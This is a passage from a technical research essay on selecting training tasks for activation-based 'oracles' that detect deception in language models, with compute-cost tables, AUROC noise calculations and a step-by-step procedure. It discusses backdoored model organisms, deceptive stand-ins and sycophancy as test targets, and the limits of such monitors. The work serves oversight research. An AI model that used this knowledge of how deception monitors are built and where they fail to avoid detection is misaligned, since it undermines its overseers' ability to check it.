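Pairwise scores have worked well enough that researchers still use them. Standley and colleagues predicted the losses of larger task groups by averaging the losses of pairs, and the groups they chose performed nearly as well as the best ones. *ChemOPD* (2026) grouped chemistry tasks for language models by the cosine similarity of their gradients, then trained one specialist model on each group. It describes the scores as local proxies and evaluates the groups by how well the trained models perform.

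Ayman and colleagues found that moving from pairs to larger groups made little difference on three datasets but a large difference on the fourth, which consisted of chemical tasks. There, the correlation between TAG's scores and the real gains fell from 0.33 for pairs to 0.05 for larger groups. Measuring a few real groups helped, and after training on just five, ETAP's predictions for new groups had correlations between 0.40 and 0.77 on the four datasets.

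*From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping* (Wu, 2026) describes the test closest to what someone building a reader would do. Wu tested whether short training runs on single subjects can show which subjects should share a LoRA adapter, using Qwen3.5-2B-Base, five areas of mathematics and two kinds of programming. In each run, Wu trained a fresh adapter on one subject and measured the change in accuracy on 80 problems from each of the seven.

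None of the 49 effects of one subject on another (or on itself) was statistically significant in both sets of runs after correction for the number of tests, though some looked promising. For example, when the model trained on other areas of mathematics, 111 answers to statistics problems changed from wrong to right and 36 from right to wrong across the two sets, which used the same problems.

Wu then added up the measured effects to predict the best way to divide the subjects among four adapters. He compared this division with one by subject area and with an even split, in which every adapter got the same mixture. All three divisions used the same amount of training on each subject.

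| Division of the subjects | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| By subject area | 50.4% |
| From the single-subject runs | 47.9% |
| Even split | 47.8% |

The measured division did no better than the even split (a difference of 0.11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.25 to 1.54). The same additive model, applied afterwards to the way the adapters were actually used, predicted that this division would beat the subject areas by 2 points, but it lost to them by 2.4 points.

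The result does not refute pairwise scores in general. The final comparison used different starting weights from the single-subject runs, trained adapters on several subjects at once, and took most of its test problems for one kind of programming from a different benchmark. Wu also trained each division only once and did not try TAG. But a builder who uses short single-task runs to design an oracle's mixture would make similar changes, and would also switch from a stand-in property to the real one. The safest approach is to test whole mixtures and see what happens when one task is left out.

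### What the measurements would cost

Karvonen and colleagues report that a full oracle run on Qwen3-8B takes 10 H100-hours. Suppose a builder has ten candidate tasks and gives every run the same total number of examples. The tasks form $2^{10}-1 = 1{,}023$ non-empty subsets, including $10 \times 9 / 2 = 45$ pairs.

| Runs to compare | Number | H100-hours at full length | H100-hours at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
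| Every non-empty subset | 1,023 | 10,230 | 1,023 |
| Eight random subsets per task | 80 | 800 | 80 |
| Adding the best remaining task each time | 55 | 550 | 55 |
| Every pair | 45 | 450 | 45 |
| All ten tasks, then all but one | 11 | 110 | 11 |
| Each task alone | 10 | 100 | 10 |

Leaving out one task at a time takes almost the same amount of compute as training on each task alone, and it measures $\Delta(a \mid M)$ for a mixture that the builder might use. Its main weakness is that if two tasks train the same skill, removing either one does no harm, so both look useless. The builder should therefore remove one task and measure again before removing another.

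At this scale, gradient-based estimates save little time. A joint run with TAG's measurements would take roughly 13 hours, and the builder could actually train 11 readers for a tenth of the full length in less time. The estimates become more useful as the number of tasks grows. With 100 tasks, training every pair takes 4,950 runs, and Li and colleagues designed Grad-TAG for problems of that size. They also suggest using it to speed up the search that adds one task at a time.

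A larger subject model needs more compute in every case. Karvonen and colleagues needed 90 H200-hours for Llama-3.3-70B, so running all 45 pairs at full length would take 4,050 H200-hours. Leaving out one task at a time, with runs a tenth as long, would take only 99 H200-hours.

### How much noise a small test set adds

A builder with a few trustworthy examples of deception might prefer to test on those and skip the stand-in. The difficulty is noise. For $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative examples, a standard approximation to the standard error of an AUROC of $A$ is

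$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_0-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

where $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ estimates the chance that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and $Q_0 = 2A^2/(1+A)$ estimates the chance that one positive outscores two negatives.

With $A = 0.85$ and 20 examples of each kind, $Q_1$ is 0.739, $Q_0$ is 0.781 and $A^2$ is 0.7225. The numerator is $0.1275 + 19 \times 0.0166 + 19 \times 0.0586 = 1.556$. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.062, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.97.

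Comparing two readers on the same examples cancels some of this error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their scores also has a standard error of 0.062. Mixing two kinds of training data improved the observer's mean AUROC by only 0.014 over the better kind alone. For a gain of 0.03 to be twice its standard error, the builder would need about 335 examples of each kind.

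Choosing the task with the highest score adds a further bias. Suppose ten tasks all produce readers with a true AUROC of 0.85. With 20 examples of each kind and the same correlation between errors, the best of the ten would score about 0.92 on average. A builder might mistake the extra 0.07 for a benefit of the chosen task, although the choice made no difference.

Stand-ins can have thousands of examples, which removes most of the noise, but they may not resemble the target. To compare the two problems, suppose the tasks' true effects on deception follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03 in AUROC. Choosing the best of ten tasks with perfect knowledge of these effects would then gain 0.046 on average over a random choice. If a score has a correlation of $r$ with the true effects, the expected gain from choosing by it is $r$ times as large.

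Testing real readers on 20 deceptive and 20 honest examples gives a correlation of 0.56, so the expected gain is 0.026. A stand-in with unlimited examples does better only if a task's effect on the stand-in correlates above 0.56 with its effect on deception. Estimating the effect on the stand-in with a gradient score weakens the link further. The highest correlation Ayman and colleagues found between pairwise scores and real gains was 0.47. If the score is related to deception only through the stand-in, the overall correlation would then be 0.47 with a perfect stand-in and 0.24 with one whose correlation is 0.5.

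The comparison depends on how much the tasks' effects vary. If their standard deviation is 0.01, the 40 genuine examples give a correlation of only 0.22, and a good stand-in is much better. The choice of task then matters less, since even choosing with perfect knowledge of the effects would gain only 0.015.

### A procedure for choosing tasks

A cautious builder could start from a broad mixture and remove a task only when several stand-ins agree that it does harm. For ten candidate tasks and Qwen3-8B, the steps would be:

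1. **Collect stand-ins made in different ways.** These might be prompted lies, a model that hides a fact and had plenty of ordinary text in its fine-tuning data, and a model with a planted backdoor. Aim for at least 335 positive and 335 negative examples of each, and vary the prompts to check for reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs.
2. **Hold one property out.** Sycophancy is a good choice because the model's own behaviour supplies the labels. Nobody should look at the results for it until the mixture is final.
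3. **Run a text-only baseline.** Give a language model the text behind the activations and ask it the same questions.
4. **Leave out one task at a time.** Train on all ten tasks, then on each set of nine, at a tenth of the full length. Fill the gap with more examples of the other nine. Three runs of each mixture take 33 H100-hours.
5. **Repeat without a clean original.** Train the same mixtures on activations from one of the model organisms, which takes another 33 hours.
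6. **Run each reader without activations.** Any success that remains comes from the question or from the reader's own knowledge.
7. **Remove a task only on consistent evidence.** Its removal should raise the average score by more than two standard errors without clearly lowering the score on any stand-in. Measure again before removing another.
8. **Train the finalists fully.** Compare the full mixture, the reduced one, and one from which the builder removed the same number of tasks at random. Two runs of each take 60 hours.
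9. **Test once on the held-out property.**

The total is 126 H100-hours if the builder removes one task, less than a third of the compute needed to train every pair fully. A second round of removals would add 54 hours, because the builder would train nine smaller mixtures three times each, both with and without a clean original.

The builder should match each positive case with a negative one that the text-only baseline scores about equally, and count how often a reader scores the positive case higher. A reader that uses only the same textual clues as the baseline would get about half of these pairs right. Subtracting the baseline's AUROC from every reader's would not affect the choice of tasks, because the readers would stay in the same order.

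The control without activations matters most when the questions differ between cases. If the question is always "Is this reply deceptive?", a reader with no activations gives every case the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. If the questions mention particular facts, it can sometimes predict the answer from the wording. When the builder keeps the placeholders in the prompt, the control can also show whether the reply's length predicts the answer.

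With ten tasks and independent errors, the threshold of two standard errors would wrongly flag at least one harmless task about a fifth of the time. Requiring that no stand-in gets clearly worse makes such mistakes less likely. It also protects tasks that help with one property and harm another, which are worth keeping when nobody knows which property the real target resembles.

The candidates could include tasks that no standard mixture contains yet. The 2026 post *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, proposes training oracles to admit uncertainty, because existing ones tend to give vague or invented answers. AUROC alone might not show the benefit of such a task, so the builder would also have to count false statements in open-ended answers.

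The final test uses sycophancy in place of deception, as a property that had no influence on the choice of tasks. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* has 1,500 sycophancy cases. If about half were positive, the difference between two readers scoring near 0.85 would have a standard error of about 0.01, not counting variation between training runs. If the reduced mixture does no better than the randomly reduced one, the stand-ins were not useful for choosing tasks, and the builder should keep all ten. If it does better, the stand-ins helped with one new property, but strategic deception may be less like them than sycophancy is. Finding out would require the labelled examples that Smith and colleagues say are missing.
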